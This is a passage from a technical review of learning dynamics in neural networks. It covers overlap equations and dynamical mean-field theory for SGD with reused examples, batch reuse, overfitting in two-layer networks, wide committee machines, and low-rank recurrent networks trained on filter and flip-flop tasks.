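In 1997, Sollich and Barber extended their exact solution for linear students to soft committee machines with erf units (*Online learning from finite training sets in nonlinear networks*). They sorted the eigenvalues of A into equal blocks and followed R and Q separately in each block. Two student units and two teacher units have seven changing overlaps, so ten blocks give 70 variables. Noisy labels add overlaps between the student and the noise. Ten blocks were enough in the case they checked, where doubling the number made almost no difference.

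For nonlinear units, even these variables do not determine the average step, so Sollich and Barber averaged over all weights with the same block overlaps, treating them as equally likely. Under this assumption, the fields on the training data are Gaussian, with covariances that weight each block by its eigenvalue. The resulting equations are exact for linear units and in the limit of large P/N.

With one unit in each network and noise of variance 0.01, the equations agreed well with simulations at N = 100 down to P = 3N. Below that, they predicted too small an error. With ten times as much noise, they still captured the rise in error from overfitting, which the theory for fresh examples does not predict.

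With two units in each network, the theory was accurate early in training but failed later. It predicts that the student units always specialise eventually, however small the training set. In the simulations, they specialised very late or not at all, even without noise and with enough examples to determine the teacher. The error came from the Gaussian assumption. At N = 1,000 and P = N/2, a histogram of one unit's field over the training set was clearly not Gaussian. Fluctuations between runs did not cause the error, as their variance fell roughly as 1/N.

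### Correlations and responses at two times

The non-Gaussian part comes from reusing examples. Each update changes the field on the current example by $-\eta\,g'(\lambda)\Delta$, because $|x|^2/N$ is close to 1, and part of that change remains when the example is used again. The same update changes the field on any other example by only about 1/√N.

Luo and Wong, in *Dynamical and Stationary Properties of On-line Learning from Finite Training Sets*, turn this into an exact description for a single student unit and large N. In the notation used here, the field on training example μ is

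$$\lambda_\mu(\alpha)=h_\mu(\alpha)-\eta\sum_{r}G(\alpha,\alpha_r)\;g'\big(\lambda_\mu(\alpha_r)\big)\,\Delta_\mu(\alpha_r),$$

where the sum runs over the earlier times $\alpha_r$ at which training used this example. Their number follows a Poisson distribution with mean αN/P. The first term, $h_\mu$, is the field that the example would produce in a student trained without it. It is Gaussian, since that student's weights do not depend on the example. The response function $G(\alpha,\alpha_r)$ gives the fraction of an earlier change that remains after training on the other examples. Because Δ and g′ are nonlinear functions of the earlier fields, the sum is not Gaussian.

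The distribution of $\lambda_\mu$ now depends on $h_\mu$ at several times at once. We therefore need the correlation function

$$C(\alpha,\alpha')=\frac{w(\alpha)\cdot w(\alpha')}{N},$$

which compares the student's weights at two different times. The overlap Q is the special case α = α′. Physicists first developed this kind of description, called dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), for disordered magnets. The functions R, C and G determine the possible histories of a single example's field, and averages over these histories determine how R, C and G continue. The calculation can proceed forward in time because nothing depends on the future. It is much more expensive than solving the overlap equations, since with 1,000 time steps C alone is a table of a million entries.

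For a linear unit, Luo and Wong find that $G(\alpha,\alpha')=\int\rho(a)\,e^{-\eta a(\alpha-\alpha')}da$, so the earlier solution is R(α) = 1 − G(α, 0). The response function contains the same information about the data covariance as Sollich and Barber's blocks. If examples never repeat, the sum over earlier visits is empty, and the overlaps at a single time are enough again.

Celentano and colleagues, Gerbelot and colleagues, and others have now rigorously proved DMFT for such models. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) studies mini-batch SGD with repeated passes when the labels depend on a few directions of the input.

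### Two steps on the same batch

The memory in the fields can also help the student. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) trained a student on labels $y=\rho^3-3\rho$, where ρ is the field of a single teacher unit. This function has information exponent 3, so online SGD needs about N² examples to find the teacher's direction, or 25 million, up to constants, for N = 5,000. The student had a clear overlap with the teacher after two gradient steps on the same batch of 15,000 examples. When each step used a new batch, the overlap stayed near zero.

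Take a student with one hidden unit and a small output weight v, so that its output is close to zero at first. The first step changes R in proportion to ⟨yρ⟩, which is zero for these labels. But it also changes the field on each training example:

$$\lambda^{(1)}=\lambda^{(0)}+\eta v\,y\,g'(\lambda^{(0)})+\text{noise}.$$

The noise comes from the other examples in the batch. The field now depends on the label, although the student's weight vector is still orthogonal to the teacher's. Dandi and colleagues call this "hidden progress".

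The second step changes R in proportion to $\langle y\,g'(\lambda^{(1)})\,\rho\rangle$. Expanding g′ in powers of ηv gives terms proportional to ⟨yρ⟩, ⟨y²ρ⟩, ⟨y³ρ⟩ and so on. The first two are zero here, but ⟨y³ρ⟩ is 324. Training on the same examples twice has the same effect as applying a nonlinear function to the labels.

The useful term contains a factor of (ηv)², so its size depends strongly on the learning rate. This is why, in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, the learning rate determines which exponent governs training when online SGD takes two steps on each example.

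Dandi and colleagues prove that two steps on the same batch of order N examples are enough to learn any direction of the teacher along which some polynomial of the label has a non-zero average product with the input. They assume a smooth activation function, although their simulations use ReLU units. The result disproves a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reuse could reduce the number of examples needed only to about $N^{k/2}$ for exponent k. If training cycles through several large batches, the gain appears at the start of the second pass. Simulations show a similar effect with single-example batches, which the proof does not cover.

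Symmetry limits what reusing examples can do. If the labels are an even function of ρ, any function of the labels is also even in ρ, so its average product with ρ is zero. In the simulations, the student did not learn the teacher's direction from the even degree-4 polynomial with either method.

The same argument applies to committee machines. Exchanging two teacher units with equal output weights leaves every label unchanged, so the labels have no linear correlation with the input's component along the difference between the units' weight vectors. With two such teacher units, the student learned only the sum of their vectors, whether or not it reused examples. Reuse therefore does not remove the plateau before specialisation, at least within a fixed number of steps on batches of order N. This result is limited because specialisation with fresh examples takes about N ln N examples, which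 is also more than any fixed number of such batches provides.

### Many passes and overfitting

*Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) estimates how many passes over the data are worthwhile in linear regression when the eigenvalues of the input covariance fall as $i^{-a}$ and the teacher's signal along the i-th eigenvector falls as $i^{-b}$, with a > b > 1. Up to about $P^{a/b}$ steps, repeated examples reduce the error at the same rate as fresh ones. With a = 3, b = 2 and P = 10,000 examples, this allows about 100 passes. For the same a and b and a large enough model, the error with this many passes falls roughly as $P^{-1/2}$, compared with $P^{-1/3}$ for a single pass.

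*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) applies DMFT to linear models on random features. Each example keeps the same label noise on every pass, so after many passes the student fits the noise and the test error rises late in training. Averaging the outputs of several students reduces this rise and gives a lower loss for the same training budget.

In networks whose hidden units learn, overfitting can begin much later than learning. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) use DMFT to study gradient flow on a fixed training set with noisy labels that depend on one direction of the input. They train both layers of a student whose output is the sum of its K hidden units divided by K. In their main illustration, the training set has P = 0.3KN examples, fewer than the number of weights. When the output weights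 start at order 1 and K is large, training goes through three stages.

| Time t | Training and test error | Size of the output weights | Overlap with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Fall together | Order 1 | Grows to order 1 |
| Between 1 and K | Training error falls slowly, test error roughly constant | Growing | Order 1 |
| Order K and later | Training error goes to 0, test error rises | Order √K | Falls to order 1/√K |

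The size of the output weights determines when the student can fit the noise. By a theorem of Bartlett's, a network of this kind can fit noise only if its output weights are of order √K, and gradient flow takes a time of order K to make them that large. Before then, the student can already learn the teacher. In the last stage, the student loses the teacher's direction, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning". If the output weights start at order √K, the student learns the best linear approximation to the teacher and then fits the noise, without ever properly learning the teacher's direction.

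Larger networks therefore start to overfit later, but only if the training set grows along with the network, because the calculation keeps P/(KN) fixed. The best time to stop training is at the end of the first stage.

To make these predictions, Montanari and Urbani approximate the student's errors as Gaussian random functions of the weights, with the correct means and covariances. SGD runs on actual networks with N = 200 followed the predicted curves closely. They prove a weaker result, that the gap between test and training error is at most of order $(1+t)^2/\sqrt K$. This rules out overfitting up to times of order $K^{1/4}$, well short of K.

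### Hidden layers as wide as the input

With fresh examples, but with K and M growing in proportion to N, the overlaps can outnumber the weights. When K = M = N = 1,000, the student has a million weights and 1.5 million changing overlaps. The symmetric plateau of a narrow committee also describes this case poorly. On that plateau, every student-teacher overlap would be about 0.7/K, or 0.0007, while the random overlaps at the start are about 1/√N, or 0.03. The differences between overlaps are then much larger than their average, so we need to know how the overlaps are distributed.

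Zhou and colleagues describe the distribution by its moments. For a student and a teacher of equal width, define

$$R^{(p)}=\frac1K\sum_{i,n}R_{in}^{\,p},\qquad Q^{(p)}=\frac1K\sum_{i,k}Q_{ik}^{\,p},\qquad T^{(p)}=\frac1K\sum_{n,m}T_{nm}^{\,p}.$$

If both networks divide their output by √K and all weight vectors have squared length close to N, the average squared error is

$$\sum_{\ell\ge1}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}\big(T^{(\ell)}-2R^{(\ell)}+Q^{(\ell)}\big),$$

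where $\mu_\ell$ is the average of $g(z)$ times the Hermite polynomial of degree ℓ for a standard normal z. Each moment therefore measures how well the student has learned one polynomial part of the teacher.

The first moments change first, after about N/η steps. Per step,

$$\delta R^{(1)}=\frac{2\eta\mu_1^2}{N}\big(T^{(1)}-R^{(1)}\big),\qquad \delta Q^{(1)}=\frac{4\eta\mu_1^2}{N}\big(R^{(1)}-Q^{(1)}\big).$$

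These are the gradient-flow equations of a single linear unit, with time rescaled and the sum of each network's weight vectors in place of a single vector. They hold without any assumption about the distribution of the overlaps.

The second moments follow after about N²/η steps. Their equations contain sums over products of several overlaps, which Zhou and colleagues evaluate by treating any finite set of overlaps between different units as jointly Gaussian. For the student-teacher moment, this gives

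$$\delta R^{(2)}=\frac{4\eta\mu_2^2}{N^2}\Big[T^{(2)}-Q^{(2)}+\frac NK R^{(2)}\big(Q^{(2)}-R^{(2)}\big)\Big],$$

and the equation for $Q^{(2)}$ contains only the same three moments. Four changing numbers now replace the whole table of overlaps. For odd activation functions such as erf, $\mu_2$ is zero and this second stage does not occur.

In simulations with K = 400 and N = 100, the equations' predictions tracked the test error of ReLU, ELU (a smoother relative of ReLU) and tanh networks as it fell to a plateau. When the activation function had only linear and quadratic parts, the predictions tracked the error down to zero.

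For erf units, the formula gives a plateau error of 0.015 per teacher unit with the loss used here, twice the 0.0075 of a wide committee on the symmetric plateau. On that plateau the student's vectors are short, so its units are nearly linear. Zhou and colleagues instead rescale the weights after every step to keep their average length fixed, so the student's nonlinear part adds as much error as the part of the teacher it has not learned.

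### Specialisation and the five-variable closure

The Gaussian description fails when the student units specialise. About K of the K² student-teacher overlaps then grow to order 1 and separate from the rest. Zhou and colleagues found no short list of variables that covers this transition, but they estimate when it happens. Let r be the lowest degree above 2 for which $\mu_r$ is not zero, which is 3 for erf and ELU and 4 for ReLU. For each student unit, the largest overlap ω with a teacher unit starts at about $\sqrt{2\ln K/K}$ and grows at a rate proportional to $\eta\,\omega^{r-1}/(KN)$. At a fixed learning rate, specialisation therefore takes a number of examples of order

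$$\frac1\eta\;\frac{K^{1+r/2}}{(\ln K)^{(r-2)/2}} .$$

Measured times for r from 3 to 6, in networks with K = N up to 560 and η = 0.1, followed this formula. For much larger networks, SGD noise should require a smaller η, which raises the estimate to $K^r/(\ln K)^{r-2}$. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the noise did less harm than expected in their simulations because the fast dynamics of the first two moments keep correcting part of it.

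To describe the later stages, they add a fifth variable, m, to the four moments. They assume that each student unit already has its own teacher unit, that all K matched pairs have the same overlap m, and that the remaining overlaps are still Gaussian. Once the student has learned the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher, m changes at a rate proportional to

$$\sum_{\ell\ge2}\frac{\mu_{\ell+1}^2}{\ell!}\,m^\ell(1-m^2).$$

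Any positive m then grows to 1, but m = 0 stays at 0. The equations can follow existing matches but cannot create them.

Zhou and colleagues tested this closure on an ELU network with N = 50 and K = 200, and it reproduced the overlaps and the loss throughout training. They set the student's initial weights by adding half as much random noise to the teacher's weights and rescaling the result to the original length. The initial value of m was therefore about 1/√1.25 = 0.89, so the student already had most of the alignment. The test supports the closure only for refining matches that are already good. For random starts, the closure misses the specialisation transition by construction.

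### Quadratic networks trained on a fixed data set

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) combines wide layers with reused examples. The student's and teacher's widths are both proportional to N, and the number of examples is proportional to N². Because the units are squared, a network's output depends on its weights only through the N × N matrix $\sum_i w_iw_i^{\mathsf T}$, so the student can recover the teacher's matrix but not its individual units.

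Martin and colleagues derive equations similar to DMFT, but with matrices whose size still grows with N. They believe no low-dimensional description can track the relevant averages. A possible reason appears in the equations that Bocchi and colleagues derived for a few squared units. The rate of change of R contains the matrix product QR, whose rate of change contains higher products, much as powers of A kept appearing for the linear student. With only a few units, this is not a problem because we can follow every entry of Q and R. For wide layers, Zhou and colleagues used their Gaussian assumption to end the sequence of products, but only for fresh examples, so their result does not contradict the view of Martin and colleagues.

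The end of training is simpler than the path to it. For training with a penalty on large weights, Martin and colleagues reduce the long-time behaviour to a few scalar equations. When the labels are noisy, these equations predict double descent, in which the test error rises and then falls again as the number of examples grows. Martin and colleagues also show that a student somewhat narrower than the input can still reach the global minimum of the penalised training loss, while students below a certain width get stuck at a higher loss.

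The inputs enter the labels through the matrices $xx^{\mathsf T}-I$, which the derivation replaces with Gaussian random matrices of the same covariance. Numerical experiments with the original quadratic network agreed with the predictions. Martin and colleagues conjecture that the two models are equivalent for large N, and they leave a rigorous treatment of their long-time simplifications to later work.

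## Simulated networks compared with the reduced equations

The convergence theorems for the overlap equations don't specify their constants, so we need simulations to see how accurate the equations are at a particular N. For recurrent networks with nonlinear neurons, we also need them to test an assumption about the weights, because training can break that assumption.

### Single runs of a committee machine

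Goldt and colleagues trained erf students by online SGD with N = 784, four teacher units and η = 0.2, and solved the overlap equations numerically for the same settings. They plotted one run for each student size. The errors agreed very well with the predicted curves, including the plateau and the sharp drop after it.

The end of the plateau is the hardest part to predict. Barber, Saad and Sollich (1996), in *Finite-size effects in on-line learning of multilayer neural networks*, calculated how finite networks fluctuate around the average motion. These fluctuations are largest when the student units begin to specialise, and they increase with how symmetric the starting point is. For K = M = 4 and η = 0.2, the small-η growth rate derived earlier implies that differences between student units grow by a factor of e over a learning time of α ≈ 140. A fluctuation that doubles an early difference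 therefore shortens the plateau by α ≈ 97, or about 76,000 examples at N = 784. Barber and colleagues added a term to the training rule that encourages asymmetry, which typically also shortened training a lot.

Committees trained with SGD also reached the predicted final errors, which supports a simplification used in the prediction. Goldt and colleagues assumed that all specialised student units behave like one another, and that all surplus units do the same among themselves, which leaves eight equations for any K ≥ M. When both layers learn, however, they compared their formula for the final error with numerical solutions of the overlap equations, not with trained networks, so the comparison tests only the approximations used to derive the formula.

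### A recurrent network built from four vectors

In a recurrent neural network, neurons feed their activity back to one another, so the network can remember earlier inputs. N neurons can have N² connections, but a low-rank network builds its connection matrix from a few vectors. In *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) studied networks whose connections combine a low-rank part with a random part. They showed that the geometry of a few connection and input vectors predicts the network's activity. Ger and Barak leave out the random part and study how the vectors change during training.

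Their simplest network has rank one and linear neurons. With h for the list of the N neurons' activities, x(t) for the input and y(t) for the output,

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=-h+u\,\frac{v\cdot h}{N}+m\,x(t),\qquad y=\frac{z\cdot h}{N}.$$

Here t is time within a trial, not training time. The vector m distributes the input over the neurons, and z reads the output from them. The vector v reduces the activity to a single number, which u feeds back to all the neurons. Training adjusts all four vectors.

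Every term that drives h points along m or u. If the network starts at rest, its activity therefore always has the form $h=\kappa_m m+\kappa_u u$, and two variables replace N. Writing $\sigma_{vu}=v\cdot u/N$ and so on for the overlaps,

$$\frac{d\kappa_m}{dt}=-\kappa_m+x,\qquad \frac{d\kappa_u}{dt}=-\kappa_u+\sigma_{vm}\kappa_m+\sigma_{vu}\kappa_u,\qquad y=\sigma_{zm}\kappa_m+\sigma_{zu}\kappa_u .$$

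This reduction is exact at any N. The output depends on four overlaps, $\sigma_{zm}$, $\sigma_{zu}$, $\sigma_{vm}$ and $\sigma_{vu}$, so these are loss-visible. Four vectors have ten overlaps, and the other six are loss-invisible. These are $\sigma_{mu}$, $\sigma_{zv}$ and the squared lengths $\sigma_{mm}$, $\sigma_{uu}$, $\sigma_{vv}$ and $\sigma_{zz}$.

With the visible overlaps in the order just given, and the factor 1/N again absorbed into the unit of training time, their Gram matrix is

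$$G=\begin{pmatrix}\sigma_{mm}+\sigma_{zz}&\sigma_{mu}&\sigma_{zv}&0\\ \sigma_{mu}&\sigma_{uu}+\sigma_{zz}&0&\sigma_{zv}\\ \sigma_{zv}&0&\sigma_{mm}+\sigma_{vv}&\sigma_{mu}\\ 0&\sigma_{zv}&\sigma_{mu}&\sigma_{uu}+\sigma_{vv}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The non-zero entries of the Gram matrix contain only invisible overlaps, so these overlaps determine how the network responds to the loss gradient, while the visible overlaps determine what the network does now. The invisible overlaps change at rates that depend only on the visible overlaps and the loss derivatives, so the ten equations close.

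### The filter task

Ger and Barak trained this network to answer a brief input pulse with the decaying output $e^{-0.2t}$. They used N = 500, standard normal initial weights, trials of length 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. The reduced model gives the network's response to the pulse explicitly:

$$y(t)=(\sigma_{zm}-b)\,e^{-t}+b\,e^{-(1-\sigma_{vu})t},\qquad b=\frac{\sigma_{zu}\sigma_{vm}}{\sigma_{vu}}.$$

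A perfect solution needs $\sigma_{vu}=0.8$, $\sigma_{zm}=1$ and $\sigma_{zu}\sigma_{vm}=0.8$. The last condition leaves one degree of freedom, because any pair $\sigma_{zu}$, $\sigma_{vm}$ with product 0.8 satisfies it.

The simulated loss and all ten overlaps followed the equations closely throughout training. The equations for linear neurons are exact under gradient flow, so this agreement confirms the algebra and shows that the learning rate was small enough, but it does not test any approximation that depends on N. A rank-two network trained on a damped oscillation, with nine visible and twelve invisible overlaps, matched its equations equally well.

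G also explains the three outcomes of the earlier comparison with direct descent. Independent standard normal weights make G approximately twice the identity matrix at the start, so training initially follows direct descent at twice the speed. Starting with $\sigma_{mu}>0$ adds off-diagonal entries to G, so the loss derivative with respect to $\sigma_{zm}$ also changes $\sigma_{zu}$, which bends the path.

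The solution itself changed when u started much longer than v. If $\sigma_{uu}=9$ and the other squared lengths are 1, the diagonal entries of G for $\sigma_{zu}$ and $\sigma_{vm}$ are 10 and 2. While both overlaps are small, each grows in proportion to the other, and $\sigma_{zu}$ approaches √5 ≈ 2.2 times $\sigma_{vm}$. Direct descent would make them equal, and either ratio can solve the task.

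### Identical outputs, different learning curves

Ger and Barak then constructed two networks with the same visible overlaps but different invisible ones, including $\sigma_{mu}$ and $\sigma_{uu}$. Their outputs were identical, even with noise added to the input, but diverged when both networks trained on the filter task. One network's loss plateaued for a while, and the other's did not. The ten equations reproduced both curves.

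The plateau probably comes from a saddle at $\sigma_{zu}=\sigma_{vm}=0$, where the network can only produce a multiple of $e^{-t}$. The best multiple, 1.67, reduces the loss to 1.11, from 2.5 for a network with zero output, and the loss derivative with respect to every visible overlap is then zero. The invisible overlap $\sigma_{mu}$ can keep a network away from this saddle. With squared lengths of 1 and $\sigma_{mu}=0.5$, the initial loss gradient moves $\sigma_{zu}$ a quarter as far as $\sigma_{zm}$, so $\sigma_{zu}$ is no longer small by the time the network has learned the $e^{-t}$ part.

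Ger and Barak call this method "perturbation-by-learning" and propose it for biological experiments, where observing how an animal learns might reveal differences between circuits that its behaviour does not. For some of these differences, learning is not the only test. The average squared activity of the neurons is

$$\Delta=\frac{|h|^2}{N}=\sigma_{mm}\kappa_m^2+\sigma_{uu}\kappa_u^2+2\sigma_{mu}\kappa_m\kappa_u .$$

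Two networks with the same $\kappa_m$ and $\kappa_u$ but different $\sigma_{uu}$ or $\sigma_{mu}$ therefore generally have different neural activity, which an experimenter could record without training either network. The overlaps $\sigma_{zz}$, $\sigma_{vv}$ and $\sigma_{zv}$ are harder to detect, because they affect neither the output nor Δ.

### Retraining on an earlier task

Invisible overlaps affect future learning, so they might also store a record of past learning. To test this, Ger and Barak trained a linear network on task A, then on task B, then on A again. Both tasks were filters, with decay rates of 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. After the second training on A, all ten overlaps returned to the values they had after the first, even though many combinations of invisible overlaps solve A.

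The explanation is a conservation law. The loss depends only on products that pair z or v with m or u, and gradient flow then leaves the N × N matrix

$$\Omega=\frac1N\big(zz^{\mathsf T}+vv^{\mathsf T}-mm^{\mathsf T}-uu^{\mathsf T}\big)$$

unchanged. This is the many-neuron version of the constant u² − v² in the network with one hidden unit.

Ω contains only four vectors, so its conservation puts four independent conditions on the overlaps, including that $\sigma_{zz}+\sigma_{vv}-\sigma_{mm}-\sigma_{uu}$ stays constant. The number of conditions alone does not establish Ger and Barak's conclusion that the invisible overlaps must return whenever the visible ones do, since four conserved quantities and four visible overlaps give only eight conditions on ten numbers. The filter task adds a ninth condition because its loss depends on $\sigma_{zu}$ and $\sigma_{vm}$ only through their product,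 which makes $\sigma_{zz}-\sigma_{mm}$ and $\sigma_{vv}-\sigma_{uu}$ separately constant.

For a large network with independent standard normal weights, however, the conclusion is correct. Put the visible overlaps in a 2 × 2 table S, with rows for z and v and columns for m and u, and put the overlaps among z and v in a second table P. Initially the four vectors are nearly orthogonal and have squared lengths close to N, so Ω² is a projection onto the space that they span. Since Ω never changes, neither does this property, and it implies

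$$P^2=I+SS^{\mathsf T}$$

throughout training. The same relation, with $S^{\mathsf T}S$ in place of $SS^{\mathsf T}$, holds for the overlaps among m and u. The visible overlaps therefore determine all the invisible ones, and the network has no room for a memory. At N = 500 the starting condition holds only approximately, with typical deviations of 0.04 to 0.06.

We can also use this relation to calculate where training ends. When $\sigma_{zu}$ and $\sigma_{vm}$ are both 0.89, it gives $\sigma_{zz}=\sigma_{mm}\approx1.59$, $\sigma_{vv}=\sigma_{uu}\approx1.47$ and $\sigma_{zv}=\sigma_{mu}\approx0.53$. The eigenvalues of G are all close to 2 at the start of training and range from 2 to 4.1 by the end. Ger and Barak report that training from a random start differs from direct descent only in its timing, but this is probably an approximation when the eigenvalues are so unequal.

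Other training rules break the conservation law. When Ger and Barak added a little Gaussian noise to the target outputs, the entries of Ω drifted and invisible overlaps such as $\sigma_{uu}$ shrank. Most visible overlaps hardly changed, but $\sigma_{zu}$ and $\sigma_{vm}$ slowly grew closer in value, which the task allows. With Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, the invisible overlaps settled at new values after the return to task A.

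A linear network can therefore retain a trace of its history under some training rules, but the trace left by label noise may contain little information about earlier tasks. Noise drives the network towards shorter and more balanced vectors whatever it learned before, so this drift may mostly reflect how long the noisy training lasted.

### Gaussian weights instead of Gaussian inputs

Ger and Barak's nonlinear network applies $\phi(h)=\mathrm{erf}(\sqrt\pi\,h/2)$, which has slope 1 at zero, to each neuron's activity before v and z act on it. The activity still has the form $\kappa_m m+\kappa_u u$, but the feedback is now

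$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N v_i\,\phi(\kappa_m m_i+\kappa_u u_i),$$

which the overlaps alone do not determine.

To evaluate this sum, Ger and Barak let N go to infinity and assume that the weight components are jointly Gaussian across neurons, so that the four numbers for each neuron i, $m_i$, $u_i$, $v_i$ and $z_i$, are one draw from a four-dimensional Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The averages in the recurrent network are over neurons, and training changes the weights that have to stay Gaussian, whereas a committee machine's averages are over inputs, whose distribution training cannot change.

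If the assumption holds, Stein's lemma turns the feedback into a product of two factors:

$$\frac{v\cdot\phi(h)}{N}\;\to\;(\sigma_{vm}\kappa_m+\sigma_{vu}\kappa_u)\,\langle\phi'\rangle,\qquad \langle\phi'\rangle=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi\Delta/2}} .$$

The term in brackets is the feedback of the linear network. When the neurons are very active, erf saturates and the average slope ⟨φ′⟩ reduces this feedback. The output is multiplied by the same factor, and the equations again form a closed system.

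The slope depends on Δ, which contains $\sigma_{mm}$, $\sigma_{uu}$ and $\sigma_{mu}$. These three overlaps now affect the output and become loss-visible, so G for the visible overlaps grows to 7 × 7. Only $\sigma_{zv}$, $\sigma_{zz}$ and $\sigma_{vv}$ remain invisible. The conservation law fails too, because the loss now depends on overlaps between m and u. In the same training-time units as G, the formerly constant sum $\sigma_{zz}+\sigma_{vv}-\sigma_{mm}-\sigma_{uu}$ changes at the rate

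$$4\Big(\sigma_{mm}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\sigma_{mm}}+\sigma_{uu}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\sigma_{uu}}+\sigma_{mu}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\sigma_{mu}}\Big).$$

Gradient descent does not keep the weights exactly Gaussian, even with very small steps. The true gradient for v is a weighted sum of φ(h) over the trial, so each $v_i$ gains a nonlinear function of $m_i$ and $u_i$. The reduced equations keep only the linear part of this function. At Δ = 1, the linear part accounts for 93% of the variance of φ(h) across neurons. This suggests that the error is modest as long as the neurons are not strongly saturated, although adding more neurons would not remove it.

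### The flip-flop task

Ger and Barak tested the nonlinear equations on the one-bit flip-flop task. The network receives brief pulses of +1 or −1 at random times. After each pulse, it must hold its output at +0.5 or −0.5, matching the pulse's sign, until the next pulse arrives. Linear networks cannot do this because the task requires two separate stable states.

The reduced model shows how the nonlinear network can. Between pulses $\kappa_m$ decays to zero, and a constant non-zero $\kappa_u$ requires $\sigma_{vu}\langle\phi'\rangle=1$, or

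$$\kappa_u^2=\frac{2(\sigma_{vu}^2-1)}{\pi\,\sigma_{uu}} .$$

Once $\sigma_{vu}$ exceeds 1, there are two such states with opposite signs, and a pulse can move the network from one to the other.

Ger and Barak trained networks of 1,000 neurons in three ways.

| Training | Learning rate | Weight components after training | Reduced model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.05 | Approximately Gaussian | Matches the network |
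| Gradient descent | 0.5 | Not Gaussian | Does not match |
| Adam | 0.001 | Not Gaussian | Does not match |

At the learning rate of 0.05, the loss curve also followed the ten overlap equations closely, while direct descent gave a different curve.

The check for Gaussianity used quantile plots, which compare the sorted components of each vector with the values expected from a normal distribution. The correlation between the two was at least 0.998 for every vector. This measure is fairly insensitive, since even a uniform distribution would score about 0.977, but 0.998 rules out a departure that large. The plots also examine one vector at a time, whereas Stein's lemma requires the components to be jointly Gaussian. If v contained a nonlinear function of m and u, its distribution could still look normal. The match between the outputs is therefore better evidence of joint Gaussianity than the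 quantile plots.

These comparisons all use N = 1,000. Repeating them at several sizes would separate the errors that shrink as N grows from those caused by non-Gaussian weights.

The flip-flop is also a favourable task for the Gaussian assumption. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, found that a network whose weight components come from a single Gaussian distribution has at most two stable fixed points, whatever its rank, and a one-bit flip-flop needs exactly two. A memory with three or more separate fixed points would need weights from a mixture of several Gaussians, so training would have to break Ger and Barak's assumption to succeed. Beiran and colleagues also show that a network of rank r can approximate essentially any r-dimensional dynamics over a bounded range if it has enough populations of neurons,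 each with its own Gaussian. Each population has its own means and covariances, so a theory of learning would have to follow many more variables.

Work on networks with full connection matrices also suggests that whether input currents are Gaussian across neurons depends on how much training changes the recurrent weights. Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) control this amount with a single parameter in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*. When training leaves the recurrent weights random and effectively adjusts only the readout, the currents are Gaussian. As training restructures the recurrent weights more, the currents become non-Gaussian in a way that depends on the task. In a rank-one network, non-Gaussian activity across neurons would mean that the components of m and u are not jointly Gaussian.

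Clark and colleagues describe networks at the end of a long, noisy training process, so their theory gives no learning curves to compare with Ger and Barak's. The same is true of *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same erf activation function. Bauer, Fischer and colleagues trained networks to produce a cosine wave after a single input pulse and measured how similar the neurons' activities were at different times. The measured similarities approached the theoretical ones as N grew. Both theories describe a whole distribution of neural responses, which need not be Gaussian, whereas Ger and Barak track ten numbers.

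### Decoding the training history

Without the conservation law, a nonlinear network might store its history in the three overlaps that remain invisible. Ger and Barak tested this with ten pairs of identical networks. One member of each pair first learned the flip-flop, and the other learned to report the strength of a noisy stimulus. All 20 networks then learned to reproduce the output of the same fixed teacher network. Ger and Barak used a classifier to identify each network's first task from its overlaps.

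After the common task, the classifier could identify the first task from either the visible or the invisible overlaps. The visible ones still contained tiny differences because training had not fully converged. When Ger and Barak added a small amount of noise to the overlaps, accuracy fell to chance for the visible ones, but the classifier could still identify the first task from the invisible ones. The sample was small, with 20 networks randomly split 50 times into 16 for training the classifier and four for testing it. Because the splits reuse the same networks, they are not 50 independent tests.

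A more important limitation is that Ger and Barak trained all 20 "networks" by solving the ten overlap equations instead of simulating N neurons. They did this to save computation and guarantee the Gaussian assumption. The experiment therefore shows that the reduced equations allow such a memory, but it does not test whether actual weights stay Gaussian through two successive tasks. Each training phase lasted 30,000 epochs, which would give deviations plenty of time to build up.

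Ger and Barak drew the starting squared lengths uniformly between 0.5 and 2 and the other starting overlaps separately from the absolute value of a normal distribution. Weight vectors with these overlaps may not exist. For example, two vectors with squared lengths of 0.5 cannot have an overlap of 0.6. Training pairs of 1,000-neuron networks on the same sequence of tasks would avoid this problem and show whether the memory survives when the weights are free to become non-Gaussian.

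## Structured and real inputs

Nearly every committee machine discussed so far has learned from independent Gaussian inputs. In photographs, by contrast, neighbouring pixels have similar brightness, and in a picture of a handwritten digit most pixels are black. The overlap equations may still apply, because they assume Gaussian fields, and a weighted sum of many non-Gaussian pixels can be close to Gaussian. But when pixels are correlated, R and Q no longer give the covariances of the fields, even if the fields stay Gaussian.

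### When non-Gaussian inputs give Gaussian fields

Suppose that the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, but not Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, a field is then nearly Gaussian unless a few inputs dominate the weighted sum. The excess kurtosis, $\langle\lambda^4\rangle/\langle\lambda^2\rangle^2-3$, is one measure of the departure, and it is zero for a Gaussian variable with mean 0. If each input has excess kurtosis κ, the field of student unit i has

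$$\kappa\;\frac{\sum_a w_{ia}^4}{\big(\sum_a w_{ia}^2\big)^2}.$$

Inputs that are +1 or −1 at random have κ = −2. With normally distributed weights the fraction is about 3/N, so the field's excess kurtosis at N = 784 is only −0.008. The excess kurtosis is −0.2 if the student puts equal weight on ten inputs and zero on the rest, and −2, the same as for a single input, if only one weight is non-zero. A teacher that uses only a few inputs is therefore a problem even if the student starts with random weights, because successful training concentrates the student's weights on the same inputs.

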